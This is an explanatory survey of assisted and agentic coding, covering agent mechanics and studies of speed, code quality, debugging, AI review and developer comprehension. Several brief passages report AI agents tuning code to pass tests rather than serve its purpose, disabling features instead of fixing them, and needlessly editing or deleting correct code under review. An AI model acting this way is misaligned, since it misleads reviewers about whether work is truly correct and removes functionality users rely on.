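# Agentic coding and assisted coding: effects on software output, code quality and developer skill

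## Two ways of programming with a language model

Assisted coding and agentic coding are two ways to write software with a large language model, a machine-learning model that takes in text and generates a likely continuation. In assisted coding, the developer writes the program, and the model completes lines, explains code, helps find bugs or comments on changes. In agentic coding, the developer states a task, and a coding agent (a program that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools) edits files and runs tests over many steps. Assisted coding became widely available in June 2022, when the code-hosting company GitHub launched its autocomplete tool Copilot. Agents followed in early 2025, and by mid-2026 most professional developers used one every week.

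A developer using autocomplete decides every step and has at least seen every line, while one who delegates a whole task may see only the finished result and has to judge code they didn't write. Much of the argument about how fast agents are, how good their code is and how much they hinder learning stems from this difference.

### How a change reaches users

Most software grows through small changes to an existing body of code, the codebase, and each change follows roughly the same path. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), describes this path on GitHub, where many teams keep their projects. A change starts with an issue, a written description of a fault to fix or a feature to add, where developers discuss what they need. One developer takes the issue and opens a branch, a parallel version of the code where they can work without disturbing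 anyone else. They write the code there, usually in an editor that also highlights errors and helps with debugging, and normally add tests. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code and checks the result. A large project has thousands of tests, and running them all shows whether a change has broken something that used to work.

While working, the developer records the work in commits. A commit groups related edits under a short description, and the team can reverse it later. When the branch is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the branch to the main code. In code review, other developers read the change, ask for corrections and merge it once they are satisfied. Users get the change later, when the team packages the main code into a release, a numbered version with a list of what is new. Teams that run a website often skip the packaging and put merged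 code straight onto their servers, sometimes many times a day.

### From autocomplete to autonomous agents

Autocomplete works inside the editor while the developer types. The model receives the code around the cursor, including any comments in plain English, and returns a suggestion that may be half a line or a whole function. The developer accepts it with a keystroke, changes it, or ignores it and keeps typing, so every change to the codebase is one the developer has typed or accepted.

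Developers began using chat for programming after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The developer asks a question and pastes in any code or error message, and the model returns an explanation, a possible cause of a fault, or a snippet to copy back. In September 2023, Copilot and Cursor, a code editor built around AI, moved the chat window into the editor, which spared developers some of the pasting and gave the model direct access to the codebase. The developer still decides whether the answer is good and where to put it.

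An interactive agent (called a "sync agent" in some papers) receives a task instead of a question. The developer describes what the program should do, and the agent searches the codebase for the relevant files, proposes edits to several of them, runs the code and revises its edits based on the result. Some interactive agents, such as Cursor's, run in an editor, while others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, also run from a command line. The model's output determines the next step by default, but the developer watches, approves or refuses the proposed changes, and can stop or redirect the work at any time.

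An autonomous agent (called an "async agent" in some papers) works without a person watching it or making decisions along the way. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer starts it by assigning it an issue, as they would a colleague. The agent starts up on a virtual machine in a data centre, finds the code it needs, edits it, runs the tests and pushes its commits to a draft pull request. The developer then gets a notification and can merge the change or send it back for revision.

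Demirer and colleagues compare these tools by which stages of a software change they help with. Autocomplete only speeds up the writing of lines. An interactive agent writes lines and whole files while the developer supervises, and helps somewhat with commits and pull requests, for instance by summarizing what changed. An autonomous agent can produce everything up to and including the pull request. In their scheme, people still do all the work of turning merged changes into projects and releases, though by the autumn of 2026 a few companies had handed that stage over to agents too.

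### The agent's loop

Interactive and autonomous agents run on the same simple mechanism. In *How coding agents work*, the developer Simon Willison describes a coding agent as a language model inside a harness, which is ordinary software that feeds the model text and acts on its output. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* also distinguishes the raw model from the system that repeatedly calls it inside an environment.

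The harness first sends the model a text made up of a system prompt followed by the developer's task. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that can run to hundreds of lines and that the developer normally never sees. The instructions include a list of the available tools, often a dozen or more. One tool reads a file, another changes it, and the most powerful runs any command in a terminal. The model can only produce text, so to use a tool it writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request to open a certain file. The harness finds the request in the output, carries it out, adds the file's contents to the end of the text and sends everything to the model again.

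A typical session repeats this many times. The model requests files until the relevant code is in the conversation, sets out a plan, and then requests edits and a test run. The harness returns the error messages. Many current models also generate reasoning before they answer, which helps in tracing a fault back through a chain of functions. More edits and another test run follow, and the session ends when the model returns a closing message instead of a tool request. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation each time. Providers charge by the amount of text, though less for text they have recently processed, so each step in a long session tends to cost more than the one before.

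A coding agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, whereas a chatbot leaves the developer to find out whether its code works. For this reason, Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* treats code execution as the defining capability. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) compares the process to brute force, because an agent with a clear goal and a way to measure progress keeps trying until an attempt succeeds.

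Code from an agent that works until its tests pass may fit the tests better than it fits the purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini described a C compiler built by a group of Claude agents working in parallel. Chris Lattner, who has created several compilers, reviewed the code and likened it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Willison (2026) relates in *58 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”* that Lattner also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests rather than at building the general abstractions a human would. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which has since been superseded, but an agent that stops when its tests pass still depends on those tests.

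### A limit on password resets

Suppose an online shop emails a reset link to customers who enter their address on its forgotten-password page. The shop has never limited these requests, so anyone can flood a customer's inbox with hundreds of messages. A developer picks up an issue titled "Limit password-reset requests".

The code is short, perhaps thirty lines, but somebody has to decide how many requests the shop should allow in a given period, and whether to count them by email address or by the computer they come from. They also have to decide where to keep the count, since the shop runs on four servers, and what visitors see when they reach the limit. The page shows the same message whether or not an address belongs to a customer, so that outsiders cannot find out who shops there. But if the new code counts only requests for real accounts, an outsider can find out by entering an address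 repeatedly, because the warning "too many requests" will appear only if the address belongs to a customer.

With autocomplete, the developer finds the file that handles resets and reads it. The developer types a comment, "at most five requests per hour for each email address", and the name of a new function. The model suggests a body that keeps the count in the server's memory. The developer rejects it because four servers would each keep their own count, and a customer could receive up to twenty messages an hour. The developer starts a database query instead and accepts the model's completion of it. Then the developer puts the check before the account lookup, so that the limit applies to every address, and writes two tests with the help of more suggestions. By the end, the developer has read all of the new code and much of the old code around it.

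With an interactive agent, the developer asks for a limit of five reset requests per hour per email address, implemented the way the shop already limits login attempts. The agent searches the codebase, finds the login limiter, which keeps its count in the shared database, and proposes reusing it. The developer reads the proposed edit, sees that the check comes after the account lookup, and has the agent move it. The agent then runs the tests. An old test fails because it requests six resets in a row, so the agent proposes clearing the count between requests in that test, and the developer approves. The developer chose the limit, the existing code to imitate and the position of the check, and the agent supplied the names, structure and tests. The developer mainly reads the diff, which lists the added and removed lines, and glances at the login limiter, but doesn't open most of the files the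 agent opened.

With an autonomous agent, the developer adds one sentence to the issue ("five per hour per email address"), assigns it and works on something else. Later the agent opens a pull request with code, new tests and a description. It has gone through the same kind of steps and met the same failing test, but the developer hasn't watched it make its choices. Suppose it stored the count in memory. Every test passes because the tests run on a single server, but with four servers each keeping its own count, the limit of five can become twenty. A reviewer who reads the diff with the four servers in mind will catch this. One who reads only the description and the test results will merge it. Asking in the issue for a count shared across servers would probably have prevented the mistake. The developer now makes decisions when writing the issue and when reviewing the finished code, rather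 than while the code is being written.

A programmer could have used either Claude Code or Codex for both of the last two versions of this job. Demirer and colleagues point out that each product works interactively on small subtasks and autonomously on larger ones, so the practical distinction is the size of the task and the degree of supervision. If a study records only which product its participants used, readers cannot tell how much of the code those participants read.

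### Vibe coding

At the far end of the scale, nobody reads the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named this "vibe coding" in February 2025. The user describes what the program should do, tries the result, reports what is wrong and forgets that the code exists. Some people now apply the term to any programming with a language model. Willison objects that this loses a useful distinction, and uses the term only for unreviewed, prototype-quality code.

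The share of code that a model wrote does not determine which way of programming was used. An AI assistant wrote every line of Wrapture, a testing and tracing library that the Python developer Graham Dumpleton published in August 2026, but Dumpleton rejects the label, having known in advance what the design had to be. Andreas Kling, who leads the web browser project Ladybird, used Claude Code and Codex to port part of its JavaScript engine to the programming language Rust in early 2026. Kling chose what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The port came to about 25,000 lines in two weeks, compared with several months by hand, and Kling required its output to match the old version's byte for byte. Both developers supervised the work they delegated, and Kling did much of this through the byte-for-byte comparison.

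It has become less clear how much code a developer must read to supervise an agent. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (Willison, 2026), published in May, Willison calls vibe coding fine for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner, but "grossly irresponsible" in software for other people. Willison also admits in the post to having stopped reviewing every line as the agents became more reliable, even in production code. Willison compares this to how an engineer at a large company reads the code of another team's service only when something goes wrong, but acknowledges that Claude Code, unlike the other team, has no reputation to lose. Each piece of unread code that turns out well also makes it easier to trust the wrong one later. By August, in an entry among the *71 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”* (Willison, 2026), Willison's criterion had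 become whether a developer can confidently verify a change, by reading it or by other means. This is one experienced programmer's account, but Willison had previously argued hard for a clear line between the two practices.

### Capability and use in late 2026

Agents can handle far larger jobs than adding a password limit. Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". His judgement matters for the evidence because many published studies used the earlier tools. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, later used an early version of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to rewrite Bun in a different programming language. The work took 11 days and produced more than a million added lines, with Sumner supervising and Bun's existing tests as the standard. In a project that Amazon released in November,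 a swarm of agents built a local imitation of the company's cloud services for testing, and made 29,684 commits in the first three weeks. At Spawn, an online game, agents change the live program and ship new versions every hour, so an error can be reported, fixed and the fix released without a developer writing code. Willison, who relays these cases, doubts that Spawn's method would suit software with higher stakes. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told to apply the fixes from a security review at Spawn, it switched off the insecure features.

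Use of coding agents has spread quickly, but survey estimates differ. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, found that 90% used agents at work weekly and 68% daily. Claude Code led with 39% of developers, ahead of Copilot at 21% and Codex at 16%. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), based on an April poll, found that 59% of respondents used agents and 37% used them daily, up from 14% in 2025. Part of the gap arises because the Stack Overflow poll included students and academic researchers, but even among its developers only 40% used agents daily. The JetBrains survey also ran later, in a year of fast change. JetBrains sells coding tools, including agents, though it reweighted its sample to correct for people who already knew its products. Its 90% figure combines agents on developers' own machines with agents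 in the cloud, so it doesn't show how many developers leave them unattended. Stack Overflow reported that use at work was still mostly monitored.

Activity on GitHub shows the same trend. In October the company counted 220 million merged pull requests a month, three times as many as less than a year earlier, and 7.38 billion commits. Anthropic merged around 2,500 changes a day into its own code in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. These figures don't measure the value of the changes.

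### The dispute over delegation

Few of the critics want developers to give up language models. The developer Lars Faye (2026), in *Agentic Coding is a Trap*, objects to full reliance on agents, chiefly because it erodes the skills needed to supervise them. Faye uses coding agents and calls them helpful and powerful, but reverses the usual division of labour. In *My AI workflow seems to be the opposite of what the industry is encouraging* (Faye, undated), the model helps to draw up the plan and Faye carries it out, typing about half of the code by hand and delegating the rest in small pieces. One reason, separate from skill, is that Faye finds it very hard to foresee every complication in a specification and notices many of them only as the program takes shape. Faye has also seen models fill the gaps with assumptions, as the imaginary agent did with the shop's four servers. Willison responds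 to this kind of worry that shipping worse code with agents "is a choice", and that a team whose quality drops should find the fault in its process and fix it with tests and other checks. Both think the work needs an experienced developer's judgement, but they disagree about whether a developer can keep exercising that judgement well while writing little of the code.

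## Help with completion, exploration, debugging and review

Developers who write the code themselves can still use a language model for completion, exploration, debugging and review. The model makes mistakes in all four, but some are much easier to notice than others. Developers lose only seconds to a line that won't run, but they can miss a wrong explanation entirely because it may never cause a visible error.

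### Completion

Some mistakes in autocomplete's suggestions show up at once, because the editor underlines an unknown name or the code fails to compile. Mistakes in logic are harder to spot. The suggestion that kept a separate count of password resets on each of the shop's servers was valid code and would have passed the shop's tests. If the developer had missed the mistake and a reviewer had too, the faulty limit would have reached customers.

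In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three trials of code completion that randomized who could use Copilot and when. Microsoft gave access to about half of 1,746 developers in a trial from September 2022 to April 2023. The consulting firm Accenture ran a trial with 320 developers in Southeast Asia in the second half of 2023. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers to use Copilot in random order that autumn, so some teams had it six weeks before others. All three companies tested the Copilot of 2022 and 2023 as an autocomplete tool, so the results don't carry over to chat or agents.

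At Microsoft, only 8.5% of invited developers signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminder emails in February to raise the share to 42.5%. Comparing users with non-users would have mixed the tool's effect with whatever made some people keen to try it. The researchers therefore used the random offer, essentially dividing the difference in output between the invited and uninvited groups by the difference in adoption. For example, if the invited group produced 10% more and its adoption rate was 40 percentage points higher, the estimated effect of using Copilot would be a 25% increase in output. The estimate applies to developers who took up the tool because of the offer.

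By this method, Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. A second Accenture trial was abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of its participants, and including it would lower the combined estimate to 21%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it.

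The evidence is less clear on whether the extra work contained more mistakes. At Microsoft, the share of changes that reviewers approved rose by about 10%. At Accenture, the number of builds (attempts to compile the project) nearly doubled, but the share that succeeded fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues consider the possibility that developers were accepting suggestions and compiling to see whether they worked, which catches only the errors a compiler can detect. The trials didn't track how many faults reached users. Pull requests also don't always become products. In the GitHub data of Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete raised commits by 36% but releases by only 10%.

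Developers reject most autocomplete suggestions. At Accenture, they accepted about 30%, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), which summarizes earlier studies. The low acceptance rate suggests that developers look at the suggestions, but it doesn't measure how carefully they read the ones they accept.

### Exploration

Before changing an unfamiliar codebase, a developer has to find out how it works and where the change belongs, and can ask a model about both. If the model says where an online shop's code limits login attempts, the developer can check the answer in seconds by opening the file. It is harder to check an explanation of why the shop's forgotten-password page shows everyone the same message. A model might say that this keeps the page simple. A developer who believed it could add a "no such customer" warning, which would reveal who shops there,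 and perhaps no test would fail.

Many people now ask a model first when they have a programming problem. In *GazePrinter* (2026), 57.5% of the participants who answered the question, most of them novices, named AI as their main tool for such problems, against 35% for Google. But the models' answers are unreliable. In *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), models correctly answered about 58% of a set of real questions about whole projects from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and much of that success came from forum answers they had memorized in training.

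Researchers disagree about which questions are hardest for models. In *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026), models did well when they had to locate a file or function and much worse when they had to explain the reasons for a design. *SWE-QA* (2025) found that "what" and "where" questions were harder than others. The best model in *SWE-QA-Pro* was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *SWE-QA* included GPT-5.1, so newer models may do better on both. If design questions are the weak point, models err most on the answers developers are least able to check quickly.

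Finishing a change in unfamiliar code no longer requires much understanding of it. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to a sports website of 3,818 lines, first without Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the job in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests instead of 4.2. Afterwards they answered questions about the codebase, such as what would happen if someone removed a certain block. They scored 7.3 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students already knew the website when they got Copilot, which should have raised their second score.

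The students who understood the code best had checked it more. After writing or accepting code, they went back to read the codebase 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other students. The other students spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, three times as much as those who understood the code best. Since nobody told the students how to work, the stronger programmers may simply have checked more. Most participants used Copilot to produce code and rarely asked it to explain any.

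White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, directly tested the use of AI to explain code. Twenty students read Java programs of 30 to 70 lines, half of them with Google's Gemini chatbot open on a second screen, and then took a quiz without it. During both the reading and the quiz, a small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower presses indicate that the main task is taking up more attention. Students reacted 11.2% more slowly when they had Gemini, and they were still slower during the quiz, when they no longer had it. Their own ratings of effort showed no clear difference. Quiz scores were nearly identical at 3.2 out of 4, but so many students got full marks that the quiz could have missed a benefit on harder code.

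About a quarter of these students relied on the explanation instead of the code. Most of the others used it as a guide, checking it against their own reading when the program looked complex and trusting it when the program looked simple. That is a sensible way to save effort if a reader can tell simple code from code that only looks simple. White and colleagues didn't report how many of Gemini's explanations were wrong, so the experiment can't show how much trusting them misled the students.

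### Debugging

A developer who wants help with a bug gives the model a symptom, such as an error message or a log (the record a program writes as it runs), and the model returns a possible cause and usually a fix. The developer can apply the fix straight away or first test whether the cause is right. Suppose customers of the shop complain of getting twenty reset emails in an hour, and the model suggests that each server keeps its own count. The developer can test this by sending every request to one server. If the emails then stop at the limit of five, the diagnosis looks right. The developer can also have the model write a test that fails because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed.

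In early 2025, Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues recorded ten advanced students with some industry experience as they tried to repair user registration in a web application of 35,000 lines (*ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code*, 2026). Three of the five who could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o finished, compared with one of the five who had only the web. With groups this small, the difference could easily be luck, but the recordings show in detail how people got stuck.

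One participant's new code failed with a database error, which ChatGPT attributed to registering an email address that was already in the database. The participant didn't believe it, added print statements to check the program's values, saw that the diagnosis was correct, and finished the whole task in 48 minutes. Another participant gave up on print statements and asked ChatGPT how to connect two functions. ChatGPT misidentified the role of the code it was shown and recommended a direct call. The participant made the change and considered that part done. When later testing produced an error, the participant spent an hour asking ChatGPT about it in different ways without questioning the original assumption, and never finished. The two participants differed in experience as well as in their habit of testing, since the first had worked in industry for eight years and the second for one.

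*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports an experiment in which programmers debugged with or without a model. The results offered little support for using one. Some participants got stuck in what the paper calls "hallucination loops", in which they kept following wrong advice that could not lead to a solution.

Repeated fixes also lose their effect when no human is involved. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) had 18 models repeatedly try to repair their failed answers to HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The benefit of each round tended to shrink roughly exponentially, and starting afresh at the right moment improved the final result. More information about the running program helps too. In *InspectCoder* (2025), a simple debugging method repaired 8.73% of faulty programs, while a system that let the model pause a program and inspect its values repaired 67.87%.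 The inspection tool explains only part of that gap, since the same system without it still repaired 58.86%, though it took more than four times as long.

Models have done well at narrower jobs, such as reading logs. Google's Auto-Diagnose examines the logs of failed integration tests, which run several parts of a system together. In *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026), three experts judged that it had identified the root cause in 64 of 71 failures, or 90%. They counted a diagnosis as successful if its conclusion or any log line it picked out gave accurate context for the cause, so a developer could still have work to do. Static analysis, which inspects code for likely faults without running it, produces many false warnings that people must sort through. According to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), explanations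 from a model cut the time to check a warning from about ten minutes to three. The method fell short of the 90% target that the company studied had set for recall, the share of relevant cases it catches, so people still had to check some warnings themselves.

With both log reading and warnings, a human still has to confirm the answer. None of these studies measured how often a model can write a test that fails because of the reported bug and not for some other reason. This matters because a test for the wrong fault can make a wrong fix look correct.

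### Review by a model

When a model reviews code, the developer submits a finished change and the model returns comments on particular lines, sometimes with replacement code. The practice is common at some large companies. *HalluJudge* (2026) reports that more than 4,000 engineers at the software company Atlassian have used the company's AI reviewer, which writes over 40,000 comments a month. The developer has to judge each comment, and either spends time refuting a false alarm or makes a needless edit by accepting it. Faults the model misses go on to the human reviewers, and do more harm if those reviewers are less careful because a model has already reviewed the change.

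Developers mark most of the comments that AI tools leave on pull requests as resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments in 341 public Python projects. Developers had resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. "Resolved" means that somebody closed the discussion on GitHub, which doesn't necessarily mean that the code changed. The rates also can't be used to rank the tools by quality, because the resolved comments were of different kinds. About 88% of those from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's, which more often suggested another approach or better documentation. The paper also gives conflicting dates for its pull requests, so it isn't clear which versions of the tools wrote the comments.

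An open discussion doesn't always mean the comment was bad. Among 470 unresolved comments that had drawn replies, developers had accepted 114 without closing the discussion. They answered that the code was deliberate in 112 cases and that the comment was wrong in 67. Cynthia and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Goldman and colleagues in which 60–70% of model-written comments stayed unresolved, so the acceptance rate depends on the setting. Comments with code ready to apply were the most likely to be resolved. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, likewise found that short comments with code snippets more often led to changes. Developers may find a ready-made edit more useful, or just easier to accept.

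An AI reviewer can make useful comments and still miss most defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests AI reviewers on changes with known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of them, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. The best systems found about a third. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports much higher detection rates, with Claude Opus 5 catching 71.9% of bugs within its first five findings, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 a few months earlier. The difference between the two papers' results may come partly from the tools, since two of the three systems in *CR-Bench-v2* could neither run code nor search the project, and partly from the models and the choice of bugs.

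Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had identified before the merge and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The second figure is more encouraging because human reviewers had missed those bugs. Human and AI reviewers tended to catch different bugs, and the AI reviewers did worse on large industrial codebases.

High detection rates can come with many false alarms, especially when most of the code is correct. If 100 of 1,000 functions are faulty and a reviewer rejects all 100, along with 53 of the 900 correct ones, 35% of its 153 rejections are mistaken. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports the same share for short functions if one in ten is faulty, and 12% if three in ten are. Both figures depend on a second judgement of which programs were correct, and under the earlier labels they were 59% and 27%. When the reviewer ran again, 28 of 167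 rejections of correct programs became acceptances. Asking only for a verdict produced fewer false alarms than also asking for an explanation and a fix, but it leaves the developer with no reasoning to check.

Newer models still tend to find fault with correct code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked Claude models to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Haiku 4.5 edited the code unnecessarily in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in every run. Fable 5.1 did so in 80% and removed the feature altogether in the rest. When the models also received output from an external checker that had found no problems, they left the code alone every time. The request to "fix" presumably encouraged edits, and five pull requests is a small sample. But *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found a similar bias in reviews of hardware designs, where models rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct work.

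### Whether authorship makes assistance safer

Assisted coding is supposed to be safer than delegation because the developer remains the author, and this is partly true. A developer can compare a one-line suggestion with the line they had in mind and reject it with almost no effort. Developers also know things about their code that aren't available to the model. The developers who told an AI reviewer that their code was deliberate could do so because they or a colleague remembered the reason.

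An assistant can write so much of the code that the developer is barely its author. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short Java method by hand and produced another by chatting with Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. They didn't know that their understanding would be tested afterward. An experimenter then planted errors in both methods and asked the participants to find them. On average, they were 20% faster and found 11% more errors in the code they had written by hand. Those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well.

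Developers may still understand their code better when they use chat than when they use an agent. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either a chatbot or a coding agent. Those with the agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code. Together, the two experiments suggest that developers understand less of their code as the model writes more of it, but neither experiment measured safety. None of the studies here compared how many faults similar developers missed when doing the same tasks with autocomplete, chat and an agent.

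Small suggestions are also easy to accept quickly. One student in Qiao and colleagues' experiment passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, then scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites several studies in which people judged code by whether it was readable, looked plausible or passed its tests, rather than by whether it was correct. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of about 115 people, those who said they read AI-written code carefully reported less automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement) and fewer bad outcomes. They also tended to have more experience, which could explain some of the difference.

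## Time saved on a single task

Writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it take up some of the time a model saves developers. To measure the net saving, researchers can randomly assign a developer's tasks to be done with or without AI and compare how long they take. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran two such experiments with experienced developers in 2025. In the first, tasks took longer with AI. In the second, they seem to have taken less time, but by then so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that METR could not measure the saving reliably.

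### The early-2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks between February and June 2025. The developers worked on open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years and 1,500 commits. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

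Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor that included an agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They reported the hours they spent on each task, including corrections after code review, and usually recorded their screens. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, splitting the work into more pull requests couldn't make AI seem more productive, as it could in trials that count pull requests.

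Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates, and the 19% figure corrects for that. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

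Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code so well that the models could add little, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and the models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up the models' code. The models also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as, in the earlier example, that the online shop runs on four servers. Developers were also too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.

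The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up the models' output and 4% waiting for it, and they were idle somewhat more often. Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, since developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount. But with only 16 participants, the evidence for any single explanation is weak.

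Becker and colleagues said that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might speed up even these developers. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to how agents affect coding speed in late 2026.

### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers' mistake about their own speed may remain relevant for longer than the slowdown. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI by 39 percentage points, even after months of using it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

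Self-reported gains have since grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and judged both claims exaggerated.

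Developers may still be overestimating the time AI saves them, but nobody knows by how much. METR knows of only one study that measured both perceived and actual time savings for the same developers, its own early-2025 trial. A systematic review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), found that studies of AI coding assistants used perceived time about as often as measured time. The studies also defined and reported time so differently that readers can usually compare only whether tasks became faster or slower.

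### The second experiment and its missing tasks

METR began its second experiment in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) and explained why they didn't trust them. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones took part, and METR (2026) had data on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (each the stored code of a project). Many of the new repositories were smaller and less mature than those in the first trial.

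METR estimated that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The change from 19% more time in the original study to 18% less among returning developers also doesn't isolate the effect of better tools, because six of the original developers were missing and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

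METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

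Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on seven of them and by 70% on the other three, so the full list takes 7.2 hours instead of 10, a saving of 28%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from an experiment, the measured saving is only 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

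Some developers also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it was. A developer who supervises two agents on two tasks for an hour might also record an hour for each, so one hour of work would count as two. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

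The direction of the bias depends on whether the missing tasks were the ones that AI speeds up most. METR assumes they were, based on developers' expectations, which the first trial showed can be very wrong. The second experiment's data give the assumption some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found a saving of about 6% overall, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD didn't calculate the uncertainty of these estimates, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the developers could tell which tasks would benefit more, even though they overestimated the savings.

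TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that these would have shown savings near the top of the observed range. This raised the estimated saving to about 20%. The assumptions deliberately favour AI, and TFD presents the figure as a rough exploration because the missing data were never collected.

The same bias may have somewhat affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says they also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, the trial measured the 19% slowdown on a set of tasks that lacked some of those best suited to AI.

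### Other controlled trials of agents

A developer using an agent can spend much less time working on a task than the task takes to finish. *Code with Me or for Me* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared Copilot's chat and autocomplete with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in April and May 2025. Twenty students who regularly used Copilot but had never used an agent worked with both tools, in random order. They solved 60% of their tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. A correct solution took 12.5 minutes of the student's time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. Including the agent's running time, the total with the agent was 27.9 minutes.

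Students put in half the effort with the agent but did not get a solution any sooner. Whether this makes a developer more productive depends on what they do while the agent runs, and one participant reported "just kind of sitting there". The time comparison is also inexact because it covers only correct solutions. Nobody solved either data-analysis problem with Copilot, so the two averages come from different mixes of tasks.

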